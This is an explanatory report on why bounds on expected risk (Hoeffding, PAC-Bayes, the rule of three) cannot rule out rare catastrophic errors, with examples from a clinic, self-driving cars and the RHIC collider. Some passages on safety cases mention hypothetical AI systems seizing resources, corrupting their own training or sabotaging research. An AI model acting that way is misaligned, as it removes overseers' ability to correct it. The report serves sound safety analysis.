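# Why bounds on expected risk cannot certify against rare catastrophic errors

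## What a bound on expected risk says

A generalization bound is a theorem that caps, with a stated confidence, the average loss on future inputs of a system that has learned from examples, using its measured loss on a sample. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to known cases will also work on new ones. Researchers now compute these bounds for large language models too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies "judges", models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe.

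People who ask for a certificate on such a system usually want to know that it will not do something terrible. An error is catastrophic if its loss alone outweighs the benefit of a very large number of correct outputs. It follows from the definitions that a bound on an average can be true, and even tight, and still allow such errors.

### Loss, risk and the sample

The input distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives, such as messages, images or road scenes. Loss is a number that measures how bad the system's output is on one input. The usual choice for classifiers is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so all mistakes count equally. Other losses can give some mistakes more weight than others. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. Missing a fire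 costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while calling out the fire brigade for nothing costs 2,000. If the same alarm were in a house worth 10,000,000, the loss for missing a fire would rise to that amount.

Expected risk is the average loss over the input distribution, with each input weighted by its probability. Empirical risk is the unweighted average loss over a sample of n inputs. Testers can measure only the empirical risk, not the expected risk that users face.

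Take a made-up program that sorts messages to a clinic into urgent and not urgent, and score it with zero-one loss. Say 80% of messages ask for appointments, 15% concern prescriptions and 5% describe symptoms, and the program mis-sorts 1%, 4% and 20% of them respectively. Its expected risk is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.024,

or 24 mistakes per thousand messages in the long run. The clinic's testers know none of these figures. They pull 1,000 messages, count 21 mistakes and have an empirical risk of 0.021. Another 1,000 messages could easily have given 27.

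*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, argues that a benchmark score is only a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity, although it is commonly reported as if it were the true value. On a benchmark of a few thousand items, a gap of two percentage points between two models is often within the noise. In a re-analysis of a public comparison of several models with the library, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

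The empirical risk is informative only if the test inputs are independent, meaning that each is drawn from the distribution without regard to the others. A thousand copies of one message amount to a single observation. Seldin warns that when inputs are dependent, the sample average may never approach the expected risk, however large n grows.

The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. Seldin's example of a violation is a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to read Twitter. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues require that the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and mix of incoming prompts all stay as they were at certification. Real deployments often break this condition, and Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, call such shifts the norm. But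 a bound on expected risk cannot certify against rare catastrophes even without these shifts, so the rest of this report assumes that test and deployment inputs share one unchanging distribution, which is the most favourable case for the bound.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest bound concerns a single system, fixed before anyone draws the test sample, and a loss between 0 and 1. It follows from an inequality that Hoeffding (1963) published in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. Write R for the expected risk, r for the empirical risk and delta for a small probability of the tester's choosing. Then, with probability at least 1 − delta,

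R ≤ r + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

For the clinic, n is 1,000. With delta = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.039, so a test with 21 mistakes certifies that R is at most 0.060. This bound is correct but rather loose, since the true value of R is 0.024.

The proof in Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from the fact that, for any positive t, the gap R − r exceeds a number s exactly when exp(nt(R − r)) exceeds exp(nts). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. So the probability of a gap larger than s is at most the mean of exp(nt(R − r)), divided by exp(nts). Because the inputs are independent, that mean is a product of n means, one per input, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of them by exp(t²/8) for any loss between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/8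 − nts), which is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for s gives the margin in the bound.

So the proof uses the independence of the inputs and the range of the loss. Which inputs carry the losses never enters.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so getting it down to 0.001 at delta = 0.05 takes about 1.5 million test cases. If the largest possible loss is B instead of 1, the margin is B times as large. For Seldin's fire alarm and 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 37,000 kroner per case, even if the alarm got every case right. An alarm that called the brigade every time would cost at most 2,000 kroner per case.

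*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) compares Hoeffding's bound with a sharper, Bernstein-type bound. Its main term shrinks with the variance of the loss, so a system that seldom errs gets a smaller margin. A second term, proportional to ln(1/delta)/n, does not depend on the variance. The same 1/n scale limits what a test can detect, whichever inequality is used, because failures rarer than about 1/n tend not to appear in n test cases.

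### What delta is a probability of

Chance comes into the bound twice, and the two are easy to run together.

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − delta" concerns the draw of the sample. Imagine 1,000 teams that each test the clinic's program on their own 1,000 messages. Each team gets its own r, and therefore its own cap, but R is the same fixed number for all of them. With delta = 0.05, on average at most 50 of the teams will publish a cap below the true R. Seldin stresses that the random quantity is the empirical risk, and that the inequality properly means that r does not fall short of R by more than the margin. Sometimes r will fall further short, just as a fair coin can come up heads 1,000 times in a row, and someone who has only the record of the flips cannot tell that the coin is fair.

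The bound "R is at most 0.060" limits only an average over the inputs, and this would be so even if delta were zero. The 95% is neither the chance that the program sorts the next message correctly nor the share of messages on which it is reliable. In the clinic, the certificate is true even though the program mis-sorts a fifth of the messages that describe symptoms.

With 10,000 tests, lowering delta from 0.05 to one in a million raises the margin only from 0.012 to 0.026. A team that saw no mistakes in those tests can then be almost certain that the program makes no more than 26 mistakes per thousand inputs. Delta is only the risk of having drawn a misleading sample, but on a summary page a tiny delta can look like a tiny risk of disaster.

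### When the same data chose the system

All this assumes that nobody used the test sample to build or select the system. If somebody did, r will tend to be too low. Seldin's example is a rule that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. A rule that memorizes the sample makes no mistakes on it, but if the sample covers at most half of all students, the rule can only guess about the rest, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

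PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds account for such selection. In the simplest case, where the system is chosen from M candidates, they replace ln(1/delta) with ln(M/delta). VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) bounds extend this to infinitely many candidates by counting the different ways the candidates can label a finite sample. PAC-Bayes bounds become looser as the distance grows between what the system learned and a weighting of the candidates fixed before seeing the data.

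For modern networks, the complexity penalty can be large enough to make a bound useless. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that bounds covering every possible parameter setting of a deep network are vacuous, meaning they are too high to exclude anything. PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter. Lamb and colleagues fine-tune a small add-on to an existing safety model, then compress the add-on because a shorter description reduces the penalty. In one configuration, the add-on to a model with eight billion parameters takes up 80 bits. The resulting certificates hold with 95% confidence and cap either the judge's error rate or its Brier score, a squared-error measure of how good its stated probabilities are.

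This is real progress, but it only improves the margin. The left side of the inequality is still an expected risk. Alquier's example of a finished certificate also bounds the expected risk, which is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Someone who wants more than an average can ask for a cap on the worst fraction of cases, or on every case. In the table, c is the cap, and the last column gives the smallest c that holds for the clinic's program.

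| Guarantee on | Statement with its quantifiers | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| the average | With probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample, the mean loss over all inputs, weighted by their probability, is at most c. | 0.024 |
| the worst fraction | With probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample, the mean loss within the worst fraction beta of cases is at most c. | 0.24 for beta = 0.1 |
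| every input | For every input in a specified set, whatever its probability, the loss on that input is at most c. | 1 |

The program mis-sorts 2.4% of messages, all of which fall within the worst tenth, so the error rate in that tenth is 0.24. Statisticians call this quantity conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At beta = 1 it equals the expected risk. As beta shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case, and *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this to move between average-case and worst-case analysis. Even in that limit, CVaR ignores inputs of probability zero, whereas a guarantee on every input covers them. CVaR can still be bounded from a sample, and *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) extends the PAC-Bayes approach to it.

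"Worst case" has more than one meaning in this literature. In the survey by Leroux and colleagues, it means the highest risk among the models that training passes through, where each model's risk is still an average over inputs. In the last row of the table, it means the worst case over inputs.

The field settled on the average because, as Loukas and colleagues point out, minimizing the worst-case loss by learning from observations is generally impossible unless the learner gets every possible input with its correct output. The usual alternative is to accept some probability of error under a distribution, which can be estimated from a validation set. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey of ways to measure risk, recommends the expected value where a decision recurs many times and only the overall performance matters. It also notes that the expected value is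 insensitive to high losses as long as low ones offset them, and it names driverless cars as a case where people may find this unacceptable however often the system runs. Sampling cannot provide a guarantee on every input. That requires a proof about the system itself, which engineers call verification.

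## What a low average leaves open: which inputs fail and how badly

Two very different systems can both have an error rate of 1%. One makes its mistakes at random, so every input has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. The other gets every input of one particular kind wrong, which makes up 1% of all inputs, and answers the rest correctly. Both have an expected zero-one loss of 0.01. Testers who try 10,000 inputs will find about 100 mistakes in either system, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives both the same certificate. But a user whose inputs are all of the bad kind gets correct answers about 99% of the time from the first system and never from the second.

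### Which inputs fail

If a group makes up a share s of all inputs, and the system errs on a fraction g of that group, the group contributes s × g to the expected risk R. So g is at most R/s. With R = 0.01, the error rate is at most 2% for a group that makes up half of all inputs and at most 10% for one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up a hundredth, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

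Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A doctor who wants 95% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients can get it by requiring 99.5% on average, but the ranges become much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution.

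Real systems often resemble the second system more than the first, because training for a low average can concentrate errors in small groups. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of lung cancer. Some aggressive types are rarer than the others, so a classifier may reach higher overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on those types.

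*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proves that this can happen for a family of simple classification problems. As the rare group's share approaches zero, accuracy on that group also approaches zero under ordinary training, but stays close to 100% under training that minimizes the loss of the worst group. The paper also reports results on CelebA, a set of face photographs that a network had to classify as blond or not blond. Only 6% of the blond faces are male. Ordinary training gave 95.7% accuracy overall and 40.3% on the worst group. Training for the worst group, with the groups labelled, gave 92.8% overall and 89.3% on the worst group. Someone choosing between these two networks by average accuracy would pick the one that is wrong on most of its worst group.

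*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. The features that marked such subsets included low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual signs.

The test data also show which inputs failed, information that the bound discards. If 100 mistakes in 10,000 tests all fall on the same kind of input, a tester who reads through them may well notice. But someone has to recognize what the failures have in common, and *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on finding such groups of inputs for language models, notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter. The group must also be common enough to appear in the test.

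### Three systems with the same expected loss

So far we have treated every mistake as equally harmful. Now let the loss vary, with one unit equal to the harm from an ordinary mis-sorted message at the clinic, which somebody corrects the next day. Suppose the clinic can choose among three programs. The steady program delays every message slightly, a loss of 0.01 units per message. The fallible program makes an ordinary mistake on one message in a hundred. The catastrophic program works perfectly except on one message in 100 million, where it causes a loss of a million units.

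| Program | Loss on one message | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Total loss over a million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.01 every time | 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Fallible | 1 with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000, give or take about 200 |
| Catastrophic | 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 100 | 0 with probability 99%, otherwise at least 1,000,000 |

A bound on expected risk, even one that gave exactly 0.01, could not distinguish these programs. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, point out that the mean is only one property of the loss distribution, and a small mean guarantees nothing about the others, such as the median and the variance. For example, they note that a decision that is optimal on average may not withstand rare but catastrophic events. The standard deviation does distinguish the three programs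 here. CVaR does too, but only if it averages over less than the worst 1% of cases.

The last row also shows how poorly a sample average represents a loss of this kind. When the catastrophic program is tested on a million messages, its empirical risk is 0 in 99 tests out of 100. Nearly all the remaining tests contain one disaster, which makes the empirical risk 1, a hundred times too high. No test of that size can give the correct figure of 0.01. The empirical risk is right on average over many such tests, but the clinic will run only one.

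### Pricing the catastrophe into the loss

A defender of expected risk can reasonably reply that the problem is zero-one loss, which is the same for a catastrophe as for a typing error, and that the loss should instead reflect how bad each outcome is. With such a loss, the three programs are equally good for an owner who cares about total harm over a very long run, and expected risk is the right thing to minimize. An owner who dislikes the gamble can assign the catastrophe an even larger loss.

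If the loss function assigns catastrophes a large loss, a low expected risk does limit their probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a loss of B or more is at most R/B, where R is the expected risk. If R is at most 0.01 and a catastrophe has a loss of one million, the probability of a catastrophe on one input is at most 0.01/1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million. The catastrophic program's probability of catastrophe is exactly 1 in 100 million. With zero-one loss, the same inequality gives a limit of only 1 in 100, because every mistake could be a catastrophe.

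All of this is correct and settles what the target should be, but nobody knows R. Testers can only estimate it from a sample, and the margin of error in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the largest possible loss B, as in the fire alarm example.

If testers run the catastrophic program, with B equal to a million, on a million messages and set delta = 0.05, the margin is about 1,224, which is B times the margin of 0.001224 for losses between 0 and 1. The true mean loss is 0.01, but even if the test shows no loss, the certificate guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 1,224 units per message. By Markov's inequality, the probability of catastrophe is then at most 1,224/1,000,000, or about 1 in 800. The testers would get the same bound by counting catastrophes with a loss of 0 or 1, because B multiplies the margin in the first step and is divided out in the second. Giving the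 catastrophe its full loss therefore adds no information about how often it happens.

To bring Hoeffding's margin down to 0.01, the clinic would need about 15 quadrillion test messages, since the number grows with the square of B. Sharper inequalities require fewer. After a million tests without a catastrophe, the best possible cap on its probability at 95% confidence is about three in a million, by a rule that the next section derives. Multiplied by B, that still allows an expected loss of 3, or 300 times the true value. Capping the expected loss at 0.01 would take some 300 million tests without a single catastrophe. This number grows with B rather than its square, but the clinic still falls far short of it.

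Some bounds don't require a maximum loss. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) lists PAC-Bayes bounds that assume either that large losses become rare quickly enough or that the loss has limited second and third moments. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) also covers unbounded loss functions, but it assumes that each predictor's loss is bounded on the domain in question, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies.

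Such assumptions can be reasonable for errors in predicting a temperature, but for catastrophes they tend to assume what the test is meant to show. Suppose someone correctly told the clinic that the variance of the catastrophic program's loss is at most 10,000. Existing estimators would then cut the margin from 1,224 to about a quarter of a unit. But this program's loss is either zero or a million, so its variance is approximately the probability of catastrophe times a million squared. A variance of at most 10,000 therefore means a probability of at most 1 in 100 million, and anyone who could vouch for that would not need the test.

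In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider the same problem for a company that decides one at-fault accident by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the car causes such accidents more often than once in 100 million miles, its expected benefit is negative and the company should not deploy it. The objective already includes the harm of the catastrophe, as the defender of expected risk asks. But to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. A guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality would require far more driving. Treating each mile as one trip, Uesato and colleagues calculate that a given margin of error takes 10^16 times as many trips as it would if a crash were no worse than the ordinary variation in driving outcomes.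 They conclude that any approach that relies only on random sampling will face similar problems, so their own experiments search for failures deliberately.

### A tiny bound on an enormous loss

Physicists met this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions between gold nuclei might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could start a chain reaction and consume the Earth.

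Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, answered with an argument from experience. Cosmic rays have been colliding with one another in space for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up inside new stars and destroyed them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, they derived a probability below 10^-19 that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. RHIC was planned to produce 20 billion collisions a year, so the probability of catastrophe over ten years would be below 2 in 100 million. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

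Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to both statements. The bound allows for an average of one dangerous strangelet over 500 million years, so it is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. For the planned ten years, the bound is 2 in 100 million, which multiplied by a world population of six billion gives 120 expected deaths. A second team had derived bounds from the survival of the Moon, and the most cautious of these, about 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that RHIC would never have got political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

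Kent stresses that his figures, including the 120 deaths, are bounds and not estimates. The absence of exploding stars is consistent with a risk just under the bound and also with zero risk, which is what current physics implies. To decide whether a bound is reassuring on its own, he asks whether one would go ahead if the risk were known to equal it. Likewise, in the clinic, a certificate of 1,224 is not evidence that the program is dangerous, but a buyer who has only the certificate cannot rule out a loss of that size.

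Putting the full harm into the loss means multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the population of the world. De Rújula reportedly called this "absurd", but Kent argues that it is if anything too lenient, because people are normally averse to large gambles. Kent takes more seriously the objection that he leaves out the benefits of the experiment. He replies that the risk was claimed to be negligible, and that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible. Others suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, which Kent puts at up to 1 in 100 million per year. He sees no reason why an unavoidable risk should make an avoidable one acceptable.

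His paper also shows how uncertain B can be. Starting from British rules on radioactive waste, he calculates that a consistent policy would require the risk of killing everyone alive to be well below 10^-15 per year. If future generations count too, the loss is ten million times larger and the limit drops to 10^-22. Even the lowest of the bounds on strangelets, about 2 in 100 billion over ten years, is far above both figures.

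The second team, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, seems to have drawn the right lesson. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they decline to say what probability would be acceptable and do not treat the empirical bounds as central. Their case rests on physical reasons why a dangerous strangelet should not form. Physicists must judge whether those reasons are good enough, but this kind of evidence could support a probability far below one over the number of trials.

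### When an average is enough

For many systems, only the average matters. In *low stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. An AI system that could quickly seize control of resources or corrupt its own training, for example, would not meet this condition.

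Let rho be the most damage a single decision can do and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of them. The damage before correction is then at most about rho × k. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall against a well-behaved system from growing faster than rho × k × √T. A hundred times as many decisions would then increase the shortfall only tenfold, so the shortfall per decision would fall to a tenth. Theorems guarantee this for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

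Rho corresponds to B here, and it has to be small. If the clinic retrains its program after every 10,000 messages and each mistake does at most one unit of damage, the program can do at most 10,000 units of damage before someone corrects it. If a single mistake can do a million units of damage, that limit rises to ten billion. Someone also has to notice the errors to correct them. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each too small or too obscure for people to understand, even though every decision is low-stakes.

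*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds this condition into an argument for the safety of an AI research assistant. The assistant works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and hands over a research paper. Its operators check the paper and reset the data centre. The argument works only if the assistant's error rate is capped and sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, more than the assistant can take in one run. Because nobody can tell in advance which errors will slip past the human judges, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one is as harmful as possible.

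Suppose, for illustration, that a run consists of 1,000 actions, at most 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 200 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions per run is then at most 10. If errors are independent, 200 in one run is practically impossible. But errors may cluster, as they would if they all came from one kind of task. Without independence, the error rate gives only the bound from Markov's inequality, so the probability of sabotage could be as high as 10/200, or 5% per run. To lower that bound to one in a million, the average error rate would have to be at most two in ten million.

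The sketch works only where an unacceptable outcome takes many bad actions, a limitation stated in its text. When a single bad action is enough, Z is 1 and Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 10 on the probability of disaster, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

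## Why failures rarer than one in n leave no trace in n tests

When a single bad output is enough to cause a disaster, we need to know p, the probability that a random input causes one. For a serious candidate for deployment, the evidence about p is usually that no disaster occurred in n tests. We can calculate how strong that evidence is with one line of algebra.

### The chance of a clean test

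If a random input causes the failure with probability p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p. Because the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 tests this gives:

| Probability of failure p | Expected failures in 10,000 tests | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
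| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99% |

For small p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests, (1 − p)^n, is very close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the product np. A million tests miss a failure of probability 1 in 100 million as often as 10,000 tests miss one of probability 1 in a million. In both cases np is 0.01, which is why the clinic's catastrophic program passed a million tests 99% of the time. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, when p is far below 1/n the observed failure rate is almost always zero, so it cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

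The threshold of 1/n is rough. A set of n tests misses a failure with probability p = 1/n about 37% of the time, since (1 − 1/n)^n is close to 1/e. For the tests to catch a failure with 95% probability, p has to be about 3/n, but they still catch one with p = 0.05/n about 5% of the time. Between these two values of p, which differ by a factor of nearly 60, detection depends largely on chance.

Testers who see the failure once know that it exists but learn little about its rate. One failure in 10,000 tests is compatible with any p from about 1 in 195,000 to about 1 in 2,100, if each end is set at 95% confidence.

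### The rule of three

Suppose now that all n tests passed. The largest p that a tester should still take seriously at 95% confidence is the one for which a clean test would have had a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on p is about 3 in 10,000.

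For any delta, the exact cap is 1 − delta^(1/n), which is slightly smaller than the approximation ln(1/delta)/n. With 10 clean tests and delta = 0.05, the exact cap is 0.26, while the rule of three, 3/n, gives 0.30. With 10,000 tests the difference is negligible. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) discusses a more general bound that allows for k failures in n tests. Its cap is the largest failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least delta, and setting k to zero gives the exact formula above.

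The cap 1 − delta^(1/n) is far tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin 40 times as large (0.012) for 10,000 tests. But it cannot be improved further. Suppose a rule gave a smaller cap c after a clean test, and apply it to a system whose true p lies between c and 1 − delta^(1/n). This system passes all n tests with probability greater than delta, and the cap c is false whenever it does, so the rule is wrong more often than the allowed delta.

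As with Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tests needed grows slowly with the confidence required. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence in the same cap on the failure rate takes only 4.6 times as many tests, but a cap a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many, all without a failure.

### Two systems with the same record

A short proof shows that no method using only the observed passes and failures can extract more information from the same tests.

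Suppose a flawed system behaves exactly like a flawless one except on a set F of inputs, where it fails, and each random input falls in F with probability p. If both systems are tested on the same n random inputs, their records are identical unless at least one input falls in F. The chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the records differ with probability at most np.

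Any rule that turns a test record into a verdict, whether a formula, a committee or another AI model, gives identical verdicts on identical records. If the rule involves chance, we can assume it uses the same random draws for both systems. The two systems' probabilities of being accepted therefore differ by at most np. With 10,000 tests and p equal to one in a million, np is 0.01. If the rule accepts the flawless system 95% of the time, it accepts the flawed one at least 94% of the time. A stricter rule that rejects the flawed system 95% of the time also rejects the flawless one at least 94% of the time.

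The same holds for a rule that reports a cap on the failure rate instead of a verdict. If its caps are correct with 95% confidence for every possible system, it can report a cap below p for the flawed copy at most 5% of the time. For the flawless system, it can report such a cap at most 5% + np of the time, which is 6% for 10,000 tests and a p of one in a million.

The proof holds however bad the failure on F is. Recording every output in full would not help, because the two systems' outputs also agree everywhere outside F. The proof does assume that the tester draws inputs at random and looks only at the outputs. Someone who reads the program's code might find F without testing, and someone who deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to fail, as in importance sampling, might hit it. In many real systems, inputs close to F also come close to failing, and a tester could measure that.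 The flawed copy has no such near-failures, because it behaves perfectly everywhere outside F.

### The floor under generalization bounds

A generalization bound is also a rule that turns a sample into a cap, so the same limit applies. With a learned system, the sample determines the system too, so instead of comparing two systems we compare two worlds in which the correct answers differ only on F. With probability at least 1 − np, no training example comes from F. Training then produces the same system with the same cap in both worlds, although on F that system can be right in at most one of them.

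The usual bounds show the limit directly. Suppose that training picks one of M candidates, fixed in advance, and that the chosen candidate makes no mistakes on the n examples. A candidate whose true error rate exceeds some number e passes all n examples with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is less than exp(−ne). The probability that any such candidate passes is therefore at most M × exp(−ne). Setting this equal to delta and solving for e gives the bound

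R ≤ ( ln M + ln(1/delta) ) / n.

With a single candidate, ln M is zero and the cap reduces to the rule of three. The cap grows with each additional candidate, and with a million candidates and delta = 0.05 it is about 17/n. The add-on that Lamb and colleagues compressed to 80 bits has at most 2^80 possible versions, so this formula would give a cap of about 58/n even for a judge that made no mistakes.

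In place of ln M, PAC-Bayes bounds have the distance between the learned weighting of the candidates and the one fixed beforehand, expressed as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. They apply to a system drawn at random from the learned weighting. Foong and colleagues count the following version among the tightest known. If the empirical loss is zero, it implies that

R ≤ ( KL + ln(2√n/delta) ) / n.

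Suppose KL is 10,000, n is one million and delta is 0.05. The logarithm is then about 10.6, and the bound is about 0.01, nearly all of it from KL. So for a system that made no mistakes on a million examples, the bound guarantees only that it makes at most about one mistake in a hundred, which is 10,000 times 1/n. Even if training had changed nothing, so that KL was zero, the bound would still be about 10.6/n.

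A better theorem of this type could remove some of the 10.6, but not all. Foong and colleagues studied the general theorem from which many PAC-Bayes bounds follow. They prove that, for any given dataset, no bound derived from the theorem can be lower than a certain value, which at zero empirical loss is 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(1/delta))/n). For KL = 0 this is exactly 1 − delta^(1/n), the rule of three again. They also trained a network to choose both the prior weighting and the form of the bound, to make the bounds as tight as possible on small artificial classification problems with some 30 to 60 examples. Setting some examples aside and applying the exact test bound still gave better guarantees.

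Bounds computed for real networks are far above this floor. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, certified 30 trained image classifiers without compressing them or adding randomness. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and accounts for how the training images are spread over them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certified a language model with four billion parameters that had learned to solve problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. To keep the complexity penalty small, they trained a large add-on, then transferred what it had learned to a tiny one with 16 adjustable numbers. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds how poorly two language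 models predict text, measured in bits.

| Source and system | n | 1/n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan, 30 image classifiers | 1,281,167 | 0.0000008 | error rate at most 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the network and the regions |
| Zhu and colleagues, language model on four kinds of task | 438,908 to 2,544,390 | 0.0000023 to 0.0000004 | accuracy at least the measured accuracy minus 0.06 to 0.11 |
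| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 0.000005 | loss at most 14.84 bits (random guessing: 15.62) |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 0.000005 | loss at most 13.60 bits (random guessing: 17.97) |

The lowest bound for an image classifier, 0.30, is about 380,000 times 1/n. The network gets about 20% of its test images wrong, so most of the bound reflects real mistakes, and no theorem could have brought it near 1/n. For the language model of Zhu and colleagues, however, the margin alone is at least 0.06 regardless of how many problems the model solves. Even a model that solved every sampled problem would get a bound that allows six errors in a hundred. The last two rows give losses in bits, which cannot be compared directly with 1/n, but GPT-2 Small had a measured loss of 7.37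 bits, so half of its bound is margin.

These researchers wanted to show that large networks learn something that carries over to new data, and they succeeded where earlier bounds had been vacuous. They did not set out to certify against rare disasters, and their bounds are too coarse, by a factor of at least tens of thousands, to serve as evidence about a failure of probability one in a million.

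### What a prior belief adds

The analysis so far treats p as fixed but unknown and uses only the tests as evidence. A Bayesian assessor instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about p before testing, and updates it with the results. This seems to offer a way around the limits of testing, because real assessors know things about a system besides its test record.

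Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far it leads. They consider software that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that it survives s hours with probability exp(−λs). To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they treat all values of λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t × exp(−λt). Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

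P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ exp(−λs) × t exp(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

When s = t, this is 1/2, so software that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. Its chance of running for another 99,000 is 1%. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, roughly the figure required in aviation, the software would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

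Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. They chose it because a more common way to express ignorance breaks down when the data contain no failures. They therefore also give a formula for observers who do have beliefs. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a number of failures and a number of hours that the observer has already seen:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = ( (b + t) / (b + t + s) )^a.

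Suppose that the software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and that it has run for a thousand hours in testing without a failure. An observer whose prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 would conclude that it meets the requirement, but would already have given it a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the test raises that chance only from 49.9% to 50%. In both cases the observer essentially had to believe the conclusion from the start.

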